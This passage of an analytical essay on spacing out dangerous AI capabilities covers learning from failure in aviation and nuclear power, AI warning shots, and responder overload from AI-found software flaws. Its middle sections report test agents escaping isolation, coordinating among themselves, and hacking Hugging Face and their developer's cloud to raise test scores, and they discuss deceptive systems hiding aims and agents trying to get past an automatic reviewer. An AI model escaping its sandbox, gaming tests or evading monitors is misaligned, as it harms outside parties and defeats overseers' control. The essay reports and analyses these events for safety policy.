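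Much of this research also has a statistical problem. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* lists both the airline and the launch studies among those that use variations of a doubtful method. The standard version tests whether organisations with more past failures are less likely to fail again, after adjusting for their past successes. But it can produce apparent evidence of learning even from random data. An organisation's attempts after its third failure, up to and including its fourth, must be a run of successes that ends in a failure. The risk of failure therefore seems to rise with each success and drop after each failure, even if it is the same for every attempt.

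In simulated data with no learning, the method found a statistically significant effect about half the time, rather than the expected 5% or so. The paper then applied a better method to more than 111,000 liver transplants in the United States and found no sign of learning from failure. If a patient died within a day of surgery, the next patient at the same centre was slightly more likely to die within a day too.

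This doesn't refute the earlier studies, which differ from the standard method. The airline finding about variety is probably more reliable than the rocket finding, since it depends on the mix of causes over a fixed three-year period, not just on a running total of failures. But the rocket figures may well overstate how much organisations learn.

### Nuclear power

The nuclear industry had a warning before the accident at Three Mile Island. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water, but they realised their mistake in time. Engineers at the company that had designed the reactor understood what had happened and wanted to send operators new instructions, but the instructions did not reach other plants. In March 1979, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, a Pennsylvania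 plant by the same designer. The operators there also cut back the cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted.

The first four links held after Davis-Besse, and the lesson would have transferred almost perfectly. The chain broke because nobody acted on the lesson within 18 months.

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island was a survivable failure. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) describes the harm to the public as too small to measure. Later that year, American power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants, compares their performance and circulates incident reports so that plants can learn from each other's mistakes. The companies had a strong motive to cooperate, because another bad accident at any plant could have turned the public against all of them.

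INPO did not inspect Soviet plants. In April 1986, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine. It was a different type of reactor with a different fault, so the American lesson about relief valves would not have helped its operators. Its control rods, which operators lower to stop the reaction, could briefly raise the power as they entered the core. Tests had revealed this in 1983, but the operators on duty in 1986 did not know about it. The broader American lesson, that operators need to hear about problems at other plants, might have saved them.

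That broader lesson spread to other countries only after Chernobyl, a far worse accident. Governments quickly agreed on two treaties, one requiring countries to report nuclear accidents and the other setting out how they would help one another. In 1989, ten years after INPO began, operators from both sides of the Cold War founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which does similar work worldwide.

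Technical lessons about nuclear safety spread unevenly even after an international body for sharing them was founded in 1989. In 1999, a storm flooded part of the Blayais plant in France and disabled some of its safety equipment. France then strengthened its plants' defences against flooding. In 2011, a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan and knocked out its backup power, and three reactors melted down.

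Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette's statistical study of nuclear accidents, *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2017), found that accidents costing more than $20 million had become rarer per reactor since the 1970s, with a sharp fall after Chernobyl. There is now about one a year worldwide. The median cost of an accident also fell by a factor of about 3.5 after Three Mile Island.

The most expensive accidents did not follow this pattern. Wheatley and colleagues found that the chance of an accident costing more than *x* was roughly proportional to *x*^(−α), with α between 0.5 and 0.6. An accident ten times as costly is a quarter to a third as likely, so the rarest accidents account for most of the expected damage. Chernobyl and Fukushima together cost nearly five times as much as all the other accidents in the data.

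The same researchers estimate that accidents on the scale of Three Mile Island are still more likely than not every 10 to 20 years, according to the University of Sussex. *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* puts the chance of an accident at least as costly as Fukushima at 50% every 60 to 150 years. These estimates depend on very few large accidents, and better equipment, as well as learning, may have contributed to the fall in smaller ones. Even so, the pattern is worrying for AI, because learning could remove most of the ordinary incidents while leaving the rare catastrophe that people most need to prevent.

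### Near misses and narrow lessons

People often treat a near miss as proof that they are safe, though it should be the ideal lesson because it reveals a danger without doing much harm. In 2002, a piece of insulation broke off during the launch of the space shuttle Atlantis and damaged a booster. The mission succeeded, and NASA did little to investigate, according to University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010). A few months later, another piece of insulation caused the damage that destroyed Columbia and killed all seven crew members. Investigators then conducted more than 200 interviews and recommended 29 changes.

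Some simple arithmetic shows why surviving a danger is weak evidence of safety. If each such strike had a 2% chance of destroying the shuttle, the chance of surviving ten of them would be

0.98¹⁰ = 0.82, or 82%.

Ten safe flights are therefore what people should expect even if the flaw is dangerous enough to destroy one shuttle in fifty.

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley found in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008) that participants judged managers more favourably after a near miss than after a failure, even though only luck separated the two outcomes. In a decision about a space mission, participants who knew of earlier near misses were also more willing to take a risk than those who did not.

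The effect depends on how people see the near miss. In later experiments, Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin found that people became more cautious if an event looked like a disaster that had almost happened, and less cautious if it looked like a disaster they had escaped. Organisations can therefore encourage caution by investigating near misses as failures. INPO tries to do this for nuclear plants, and OpenAI did something similar when it built tests from its model's unexpected behaviour.

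However, these links in the chain conflict. Madsen and Desai found that organisations learn little from near misses and small failures, and that the size of a failure affects how well they learn from it. People may therefore be least likely to act on the incidents they are most likely to survive, so it may be unrealistic to expect both links to hold with a probability of 80%.

Lessons can also be too narrow. People naturally replace the valve that stuck or enlarge the sewer that overflowed, which may do nothing to prevent the next failure. The test OpenAI built after the Hugging Face break-in may help prevent another break-in, but it would not stop a person from getting help with a biological weapon. A broader lesson, such as that models given very hard tasks may exceed their permissions, could also help reduce the risks of automated AI research.

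Broad lessons are risky too, because people may apply them to the wrong thing. AI Impacts lists mad cow disease among the events that increased European opposition to genetically modified food, although the disease had spread through cattle feed made from animal remains. The best response to both problems is to keep asking about causes until one explains more than a single event, as the airline did after its de-icing accident. That takes time, which is a good argument for a longer gap.

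### Whether learning makes the last failure worse

If people learn from each incident and improve their safeguards, they may go on to build more powerful systems, whose failures would be worse. *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, 2024) develops this worry into an argument against safety measures in general.

They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would not prevent the fall, but it would let her climb higher first, so she is better off without it. The argument about AI has four premises:

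- A serious safety failure will happen at some point.
- The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result will be.
- Safety measures delay the first failure until AI is more powerful.
- People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

Under these premises, each lesson from a small incident helps developers go ahead with riskier work. OpenAI's response to Astra partly fits this pattern, because the company went ahead with a delayed training run once it had secured its systems.

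The argument depends mostly on its first premise. Suppose a low fall does 1 unit of harm and a high fall does 10. If the climber is sure to fall, the chalk makes the harm ten times greater. But if the chalk and her growing skill give her a probability *q* of never falling, the expected harm with chalk is 10(1 − *q*), which is lower than 1 if *q* is above 90%. If the high fall is only twice as bad as the low one, *q* only has to be above 50%.

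Cappelen and colleagues doubt that AI safety can become reliable enough, because every safeguard depends on fallible people somewhere and preventing harm takes precision that causing it does not. They also expect the balance between safety and danger to fluctuate, so even a brief lapse could be disastrous once AI is very powerful. The nuclear record partly supports them, since the industry prevented many moderate accidents but not the largest ones.

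One reply is that the argument looks only at the first failure. Cappelen and colleagues give the example of a terrorist who plans to attack a village, then a town, then a city, where people can save only the village. Saving the village makes the first attack larger, because the town is now attacked first, but saving it is obviously still right. Likewise, preventing a small AI disaster is a mistake only if that disaster would have prevented or reduced a larger one.

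The argument therefore relies on people learning from failure, just as the case for spacing does. An early AI disaster would not destroy the chips, the published methods or the downloaded weights, so developers could soon resume from the level of capability they had already reached. If they learned nothing, the small disaster would only add to the harm of the large one.

Cappelen and colleagues answer that their reasoning applies again to every new climb. Whatever people learn from one fall, better safeguards will make the next fall higher. But this holds only if people always resume climbing. They admit that they have no decisive argument against the hope that a bad enough failure would make people stop for good, though they consider that hope somewhat naive. Their argument is therefore a real objection to spacing if developers use the gaps only to repair the last fault and carry on, but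 a much weaker one if an incident can also persuade people to stop.

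## Whether AI warning shots change what people do

A warning shot can persuade people to change what they do only if it happens in time and they take it as a sign of something worse. Researchers and campaigners have argued since at least 2019 about whether AI will produce one and whether anyone would respond. For most of that time they relied on thought experiments and comparisons with other disasters. In July 2026, AI models under test at OpenAI attacked another company, Hugging Face. That incident is now the best evidence of how companies and governments react.

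### Whether a warning will come

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano imagines a world full of AI systems that seek influence. While they are weak, they mostly make themselves useful, but occasionally one fails badly, as when an automated company runs off with the money. People broadly understand the danger, but they can't tell how large it is and reducing it is expensive, so Christiano thought they might do little until they had a clear warning shot. He added that if people became good at stopping small failures early, they might never see a medium-sized one, and the next failure could be too large to recover from.

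Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose AI causes ten medium-sized incidents for every catastrophe, all independent of one another. The chance that the catastrophe comes first is 1 in 11, or 9%. Now suppose that better safeguards prevent 90% of the medium-sized incidents but only 20% of the catastrophes. That leaves one incident for every 0.8 catastrophes, and the chance that the catastrophe comes first rises to

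0.8 / 1.8 = 0.44, or 44%.

People are still safer than before, because both kinds of event have become rarer. But they are much less likely to get a warning.

In 2020, AI safety researchers debated a different argument, that there will be no warning of AI systems that deliberately hide their aims. Training an advanced model costs far more than running it, so its developer will run many copies, and most other organisations will license it or imitate it. The developer will also use the model to help build the next one. The systems in use at any time will therefore be much alike, and if one is hiding bad aims, the others probably are too. A deceptive system might act early, while people could still stop it, if a successor with different aims was about to replace it. Systems that share the same aims don't have that reason to hurry, so they could wait until they were able to act together and succeed.

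Critics of this argument replied that companies train the same basic model further for different jobs, which could give the copies different aims. They also pointed out that a system may be bad at deception, so it might get caught trying something, or a researcher might expose it in a laboratory. There would be no warning only if AI systems went straight from barely deceiving anyone to coordinating perfectly. Defenders answered that catching a deceptive model before release hardly counts as a warning shot, because the model has done no harm. This is partly a dispute about what "warning shot" means, but it matters if people respond only to harm.

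*Preparing for a warning shot*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says the old assumption that there would be no warning now looks weaker. Its reasons are that AI systems have turned out to be strong at some tasks and weak at others, and that progress could be slow enough for people to see trouble coming. The post concludes that partial and ambiguous warnings are plausible, and that planning how to use them is neglected.

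So far, the optimists have been right that there would be warnings. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens of incidents, across all the major AI companies, in which agents acted against the intentions of their developers or users. A later, more capable system could still give no warning.

### Whether people would respond

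In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022), Nate Soares of MIRI recalls that in early 2021 he urged fellow campaigners to treat COVID-19 as a trial run and practise on pandemic policy. One obvious goal was to stop gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them. This should have been far easier than restraining AI. The pandemic had just killed millions of people, and by Soares's account few people had much to gain from the research, whereas AI has enormous commercial interests behind it. By October 2022, he thought the campaigners had achieved almost nothing.

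Several replies to Soares challenge this. One reader lists threats that governments did act on, including terrorism after 11 September 2001, the Y2K computer bug and asteroids. Another had worked on pandemic policy in Britain and found it easy to influence. A third points out that campaigns for major American laws usually take six to ten years, so less than two years was too short a trial.

That third reply looks partly right. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to a book by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, says that by 2025 the US government seemed inclined to stop funding gain-of-function research, though other countries had done little to coordinate. But a government response that comes five years after a warning would be much too slow for dangerous capabilities that arrive seven months apart.

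Another reply to Soares suggests that a warning might lead AI companies to slow down even if no government acted. Soares's defenders were open to this, since he had more hope for the best companies than for the best governments. But one reader ran a prediction market on whether some prominent event would make mainstream AI researchers take the risk more seriously by 2028, and it stood at only 7%.

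*Will there be warning shots?* adds the worry that people will learn the wrong lesson. Yudkowsky and Soares most fear a superintelligence, which they think would leave no survivors. Any disaster that people survive would therefore come from a weaker system, and people could blame it on something else. For example, if a terrorist used AI to make a bioweapon, companies could argue that the world urgently needed better AI to defend itself.

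Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that AI developers can find the cause of a failure the way NASA's engineers did after the Apollo 1 fire. When a model misbehaves, its developer usually retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without knowing what caused it. They do think a small disaster could lead to strict limits on AI, but only if people in government already wanted such limits and had prepared for the opportunity.

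### Eight criteria for a useful warning

In 2026, researchers who want a halt to frontier AI development proposed eight criteria that an event must meet to prompt an effective response. Their cases include one where AI plays a large part in a cyberattack on essential services.

| Criterion | What it requires | An AI-assisted attack on essential services |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event happens | Likely, since attackers have already hit power and fuel supplies without AI |
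| Timely | It comes while people can still prevent something worse | Likely, for the same reason |
| Visceral | It makes a strong impression | Yes, if it disrupts daily life |
| Sudden | People feel the harm within a short time | Doubtful, if attacks get worse little by little |
| Unexpected | It changes what people believe | Doubtful, since experts have warned of such attacks for years |
| Attributed to AI | People accept that AI was an important cause | Fairly likely, since automated attacks can leave recognisable traces |
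| Backlash | It turns people against further AI development | Doubtful, since defenders also want better AI |
| Response available | Someone has a workable policy ready | Depends on preparation, whatever the event |

How people respond to an incident depends less on its technical severity than on how much it inconveniences them. In 2015, hackers cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, but the attack made little lasting impression outside the security profession. In 2021, criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, but not its pipeline controls. The company shut the pipeline anyway, drivers queued for petrol, and the White House became involved.

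A pandemic that someone started with AI's help would certainly get people's attention, but they might not trace it to AI or turn against AI because of it. Scientists still dispute where COVID-19 came from, and finding out whether a chatbot had helped start a pandemic would be even harder. AI would probably also help develop the vaccine, which would make AI more popular.

People can also fail to attribute harm to AI for more mundane reasons. Suppose an AI system that controls equipment in intensive care units begins killing patients. One hospital might blame a power cut and another a faulty update. By the time investigators connected the deaths, many people would have settled on an explanation and lost interest. Campaigners for a pause in AI development conclude from examples like this that a warning works only on people who already know what it would mean.

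Eight criteria are a lot to meet. If an event had an independent 80% chance of meeting each one, it would meet all eight only

0.8⁸ = 0.17, or 17%

of the time. But if seven were enough, the figure would be 50%. The pessimism therefore depends heavily on whether every criterion is really necessary, and the Hugging Face incident suggests that some are not, at least for changing a company's behaviour.

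### Harm too gradual to notice

The criterion that a warning shot be sudden is a problem for spacing capabilities apart, because people get used to harm that grows slowly. Police and armies have introduced drones and armed robots in small steps, from drones that drop tear gas to Ukrainian assaults using only unmanned machines, and none caused a worldwide outcry. *Will there be warning shots?* predicts that AI systems' attempts to escape human control won't cause one either, because each will be only a little more competent than the last and the subject will already be old news.

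Christiano describes an AI failure in which nobody can point to the moment when things went wrong. AI systems get better at whatever people can measure, so a police force with powerful AI might reduce reported crime by discouraging reports. Meanwhile, people would get richer, and experts would honestly disagree about whether life was improving.

Spacing AI incidents apart makes each one easier to investigate, but it can also keep a government from becoming alarmed enough to act. Suppose a government acts only when it sees three serious incidents within six months. If six incidents occur four months apart, no six-month period contains more than two of them, and the government never acts. If the same six occur two months apart, the government acts in month 4, when the third occurs.

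Good records would remove much of this disadvantage. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious in depth. With such a log, a government could count six incidents spread over two years as easily as six that happened close together.

### Acting without a disaster

Some AI researchers argued in 2026 that governments don't need a disaster to start regulating AI. They said people who think otherwise are comparing AI with the wrong dangers. Politicians could wait for a drug scandal or a plane crash before regulating because they were unlikely to be among the victims. An AI catastrophe could kill everyone, including politicians, so once they understand this, they should treat it like the threat of war. Job losses and public statements by experts, such as Pacing the Frontier, could draw their attention to the danger.

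These researchers compare AI with nuclear weapons, which governments took seriously before anyone had exploded one. But governments that understood the danger early used that knowledge to build bombs, and talks on controlling them began only after Hiroshima and soon failed. Critics add that most people form beliefs about danger emotionally, from events they can picture, though a vivid fictional scenario might have the same effect as a real disaster.

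The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is better evidence, because it alarmed governments without killing anyone. The chatbot reached 100 million users within two months. Several countries then founded AI safety institutes, and the European Union amended its AI Act. The international summit at Bletchley Park produced only a non-binding declaration. California's SB 53 took effect before OpenAI rated any model High for hacking. Governments can evidently act in advance, but so far they have done so mainly through measures that put little burden on AI companies.

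### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July 2026 that it had suffered an unusually automated cyberattack. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that its own models were responsible. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that the models had been taking a cybersecurity test in an isolated environment, left that environment, and broke into Hugging Face for information that would raise their scores. The immediate damage was limited. Many people called the incident a warning shot, and OpenAI later did too, according to *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a "Warning Shot" to the World* (Muncaster, 2026).

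OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the company's technical report. In late May, an internal team noticed agents going online without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, but the staff on duty decided the test could continue. On 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI's agents also gained control of part of the company's own cloud systems.

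The event surprised people inside the industry less than people outside it. An OpenAI employee told Booth that related incidents had been "happening for a while", and that staff always tried to fix the weaknesses. In April, Anthropic had disclosed that a researcher received an email from a model that should not have been able to send one. Axios reports that after the July attack, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had also hacked real systems during testing. OpenAI stopped some of its training only after the attack on another company. This pattern fits the prediction that people get used to small warnings.

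On the eight criteria, the incident was timely, fairly sudden and surprising to the public. It was hardly visceral, since nobody was hurt and most people would not have noticed any effect. Attribution was clear only because OpenAI came forward. Hugging Face had gone to the police before it knew whose models were responsible.

The incident also bears on the 2020 argument that similar AI systems would act together without warning. According to Muncaster, METR found that 1,206 agents that should have been isolated from one another were exchanging messages, and that more than 700 took part in the attack. The agents coordinated, as the argument predicted, but they did not wait until they were sure of success. However, they were trying to get a better test score, so their behavior is weak evidence about systems with long-term aims and a reason to wait.

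### The sceptical reading

Some commentators think human carelessness caused the incident and journalists turned it into a story about rogue machines. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, argues that OpenAI had not properly restricted its agents, which then followed a logical route to an outside server. On this reading, talk of agents forming their own "civilizations" mostly advertises how powerful the companies' products are. Cris Thomas, a security specialist whom Muncaster quotes, similarly argues that people designed the experiment, lowered the safeguards and let it continue after the first warnings.

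The sceptics are right about the carelessness. Heidy Khlaaf, who used to audit safety systems for nuclear plants, told Booth that the test environment was never truly sealed off. Nuclear plants often have no physical connection to the internet. But weak restrictions explain how the agents got out much better than they explain why the agents then attacked another company. Axios reports that OpenAI traced this partly to its training, which had sometimes rewarded models for completing tasks by unintended methods. A developer can be negligent and also have a model with a dangerous tendency, and it would need to correct both.

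Higgins is also right that outsiders know less than they should. OpenAI asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to study only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the warnings OpenAI missed in May and June and the break-in to its own systems on 19 July. METR's report did not assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or whether its planned repairs were adequate. Other companies depend largely on OpenAI's own account for those questions, which matter most to anyone hoping to avoid the same mistakes.

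### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI responded quickly. It paused some training for two weeks, then resumed smaller-scale work under stricter isolation and added monitoring. Anthropic also temporarily paused some training, as Kahn (2026) noted in *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face*, but that pause may not have been a response to the incident.

One reason for the speed is that OpenAI already had many of the tools it needed. Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the attack. The employee who spoke to Booth said the company closely monitored agents doing ordinary internal work, but models under evaluation ran on a separate system without monitoring by default. Much of the lesson was therefore to extend existing safeguards to that system. A danger that required a new kind of safeguard would have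 taken longer to address.

OpenAI's evidence that the changes worked comes from simulated tests, including the one in which GPT-5.6 Sol attempted forbidden shortcuts in 56% of runs and Astra in none. In another test, an automatic reviewer rejected an action the model tried to take. The model could then stop, look for a safer method, or try to get past the reviewer. OpenAI reports that Astra never tried to get past it.

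These are large improvements, but a result of zero has limits. If a test has *n* independent runs and none goes wrong, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*, which is 3% for a hundred runs. Even a tiny rate matters when a company runs many agents at once. Suppose each agent had a 0.1% chance of attempting something forbidden. Among 1,206 independent agents, the number that METR found exchanging messages, the chance of at least one attempt would be

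1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁶ = 0.70, or 70%.

In July the agents also shared ideas with one another, so one attempt could have led to many more. OpenAI therefore needs monitoring as well as better training.

### What lawmakers changed

No state law required OpenAI to disclose the incident. Booth explains that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act make large AI companies report critical safety incidents, but only those that put over 50 people at risk of death or serious injury or threaten to destroy over $1 billion of property. Alex Bores, who sponsored the New York law, said that the version the legislature first passed would have covered the attack, and that lobbying by OpenAI and others had weakened the bill. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the senator behind SB 53, called the gap in California's law a mistake.

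A threshold this high excludes most of the incidents from which people could safely learn. If AI incidents followed the pattern Wheatley and colleagues found for nuclear accidents, with the same exponent α of 0.5 to 0.6, there would be roughly 32 to 63 incidents above $1 million for every one above $1 billion (1,000^0.5 to 1,000^0.6). A law that required reports only of incidents above $1 billion would then miss at least 30 costly incidents for each one it covered. AI incidents may follow a different pattern, and the state laws count the harm an incident risks as well as the harm it does. Still, a rule based on the kind of event, such as any unauthorised attack on an outside system, would have covered the Hugging Face incident whatever the damage.

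Since July, officials have asked questions and made proposals. Axios reports that in August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI and other states' attorneys general asked it to preserve documents. California lawmakers questioned AI executives at a hearing and called for a wider set of safeguards (Leathley, 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*). By October, Illinois had joined California and New York in enacting a frontier AI law that covers incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

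On 3 September, five sponsors of these three states' laws published *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026). They called the recent incidents a warning shot and asked AI companies to agree immediately on a joint framework for pacing development, which outsiders could verify. They still wanted government action, but took the unusual step for legislators of asking the companies they regulate to act first because, they said, AI was likely to advance faster than governments could respond.

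The most ambitious proposals came on 7 December, the first day of the California legislature's new session. Lawmakers introduced bills for a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, stronger human oversight, safety standards and emergency shutdown plans, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). SB 53 passed in September of its session's first year and took effect the following January. On the same timetable, the new bills would take effect in January 2028, more than 17 months after the attack. At OpenAI's recent rate of one crossing every seven months, two more would happen in that time.

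### How long people had to learn

OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July and gave Astra the first Critical rating for hacking on 1 September, so 42 days separated the public warning from the next threshold crossing.

| Event in 2026 | Date | Days after OpenAI's disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI says Astra may be at the Critical level | 7 August | 17 |
| OpenAI, METR and Redwood publish their reports | 26 August | 36 |
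| OpenAI confirms the Critical rating | 1 September | 42 |
| OpenAI releases Astra | 3 September | 44 |
| California lawmakers introduce new bills | 7 December | 139 |

The 42-day gap was long enough for OpenAI to change how it trained and tested its models, but far too short for legislatures to respond. Other companies had much less time than OpenAI, because the detailed reports came out only six days before the rating and eight days before the release.

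The gap would have been longer if OpenAI had recognised the earlier signs. The alert on 27 June came 66 days before the Critical rating, and the internal team's observation in late May came more than three months before it. Acting on that observation would have more than doubled the time available without delaying any model. Companies can therefore gain some of the benefits of spacing by acting on warning signs sooner.

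The two events, 42 days apart, also involved the same hazard. A model that hacks an outside company during a test needs much the same isolation and monitoring as a model rated Critical for hacking, so the lesson from one applied almost directly to the other. Lessons are harder to apply to a different hazard. The new monitoring should apply to automated AI research inside the same company, but hardly at all to biological misuse.

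Lawmakers have moved more slowly, but their proposals are broader. The California moratorium would apply to self-improving AI, although the models that attacked Hugging Face were trying to pass a hacking test. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has yet reported crossing its threshold for automated AI research, so there may still be time to pass a law first. A gap of a few weeks can be enough for a company to fix the fault that caused an incident, but a legislature probably needs a gap of more than a year to apply the lesson to the next danger.

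## Too many hazards at once

If several dangerous capabilities arrive together, the people who have to respond may be overloaded and leave some dangers waiting while they deal with others. The capabilities may also combine, so that an AI system with all of them can do something that none of them allows alone. These are independent objections to capabilities arriving together. Hiring more staff, for example, would relieve an overload but would not stop capabilities from combining.

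### One team and three hazards

Suppose a single team needs six months to build safeguards against a hazard and can work on only one hazard at a time. One hazard left unguarded for one month counts as one *hazard-month*. If three hazards arrive on the same day, the team deals with the first by month 6, the second by month 12 and the third by month 18, so the total is

6 + 12 + 18 = 36 hazard-months.

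If the hazards arrive six months apart, the team finishes with each one just as the next appears, and the total is 6 + 6 + 6 = 18. Bunching the arrivals doubles that total when one team has to handle them all. It made no difference in the earlier comparison of even and paired schedules, because every response there went ahead at full speed.

Now suppose that four of the six months go on shared work, such as securing a model's weights, which the team has to do only once on either schedule. The first hazard still takes six months, but each later one takes two. Three hazards at once then leave 6 + 8 + 10 = 24 hazard-months, and three spaced hazards leave 6 + 2 + 2 = 10. Sharing this work lowers the total on both schedules.

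| Responders | Three hazards at once | Three hazards six months apart |
|---|---|---|
| One team, no shared work | 36 | 18 |
| One team, four months of shared work | 24 | 10 |
| Three teams, no shared work | 18 | 18 |
| Three teams, four months of shared work | 18 | 10 |

With three teams and no shared work, the advantage of spacing disappears. With shared work some of it remains, because all three hazards have to wait for the shared work if they arrive together, whereas on the spaced schedule it is finished before the second hazard appears. (This assumes that three teams can't do the shared work any faster than one.)

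The figures also depend on work starting only when a hazard arrives. Suppose one team sees three hazards coming a year ahead and starts work immediately, and that work on one hazard doesn't help with the others. The team finishes with two before they arrive, and only the third goes unguarded, for six months. Expected hazards that arrive together can therefore be much safer than unexpected hazards that are spaced apart.

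### A flood from a single capability

In April 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had a comparable model. By 22 May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and several said they were finding bugs over ten times faster than before.

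Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose maintainers are often volunteers. By the same date it had reported about 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had patched 75. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, which would be manageable if there were only a few. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed more time to write patches.

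Anthropic's dashboard (2026) gives the totals for open-source software on 2 November, including flaws of every severity and those that other Claude models found.

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without a review | 5,087 |
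| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. Review was an even narrower bottleneck. If the firms started in April, they reviewed about 900 findings a month. At that rate, the rest would take almost three years, even if the models found nothing more. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) introduced a way for projects to receive unreviewed findings. This removes the review bottleneck by shifting more of the checking to maintainers.

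The security company VulnCheck is harsher. It counted only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger, and in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) it says the result looks like "a staggering failure". But the public figures leave out a lot of successful work. Cornelißen points out in *Glasswing* (2026) that they don't include what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products.

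The small team behind curl, a data-transfer tool with perhaps 30 billion installations, has been overloaded with security reports. In *The pressure*, Stenberg (2026) writes that they were arriving at twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024. On one day in May the project received 18 reports, as many as it used to get in two months, according to Stenberg's weekly email of 18 May 2026. Many people were using AI to look for bugs, and most of the reports had nothing to do with Glasswing. Mythos's first scan of curl had found a single minor flaw.

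Curl's maintainers refused all vulnerability reports throughout July so that they could recover. Stenberg thought this was possibly their best decision in a long while, but did not yet know whether attackers had benefited. By October the project had 22 vulnerabilities waiting for its next release, one of them serious enough to bring the release forward (Stenberg, 2026, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*).

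A steady stream of reports is in one way worse than the three hazards in the example, because the team there eventually finishes. If a project can handle 30 reports a month but receives 35, its backlog grows by five every month as long as the stream continues.

### More hands, human and artificial

The same flood was much less of a problem for organisations with paid staff. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Companies using another Anthropic tool patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic says this patching was faster than in open-source software largely because the companies were fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. The table above shows the same effect when teams are added.

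AI can also do some of the responders' work. GitHub and Microsoft cut thousands of raw AI findings down to 99 checked reports for six projects (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*). The maintainers of Linux, the operating system that runs most of the world's servers, were "completely overwhelmed" at one point (Tom's Hardware, *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release*). But Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* describes one part of Linux that received more AI-written fixes than bug reports. In November, Linux's creator, Linus Torvalds, saw signs that the surge in AI-prompted patches had peaked, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026).

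It therefore helped that AI learned to find and fix flaws at roughly the same time. If it had learned to find them several years before it could fix them, volunteers would have had to write every patch themselves. Spacing capabilities apart is harmful when the one defenders need arrives late.

The overload has not yet led to a wave of known attacks. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws it traces to Anthropic. That is mildly reassuring, but the count leaves out flaws that nobody has published or patched, which are the most useful to attackers.

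Glasswing shows that one capability can overload its responders within weeks, but not that a second would overload the same people. Curl's volunteers would not be asked to contain a disease outbreak, so for them and for public health officials, it matters less whether hacking and biology capabilities arrive together. The people who would have to handle both are those who deal with AI in general: safety staff at the developers, testers at institutes such as AISI, and lawmakers. They are relatively few, and it takes years to train a good tester or pass a good law, so the groups that would most need extra teams if both capabilities arrived together would also have the most trouble finding them.

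### When the second disaster comes before recovery

So far the hazards have only required people to build safeguards. If one of them causes a disaster, the same people may also have to deal with the damage. *Why We Can No Longer Ignore Consecutive Disasters* (De Ruiter, Couasnon and colleagues, 2020) studies this problem in natural hazards. It defines *consecutive disasters* as two or more disasters whose direct effects overlap in the same place, with the later one striking before people have recovered from the earlier one.

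Japan had a series of natural hazards in the summer of 2018. An earthquake hit Osaka on 18 June, and ten days later heavy rain began to cause floods and landslides that killed 246 people. A heatwave and several storms followed. On 4 September the strongest typhoon in 25 years struck, and a day and a half later an earthquake in Hokkaido killed at least 41 people and cut off power to about three million.

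When an earthquake struck Haiti in 2010, the country was still recovering from several tropical cyclones that had hit about 18 months earlier. The earthquake left 1.5 million people homeless and contributed to the return of cholera after more than a century, which put more pressure on already struggling health services. A richer country might have recovered from the cyclones in those 18 months.

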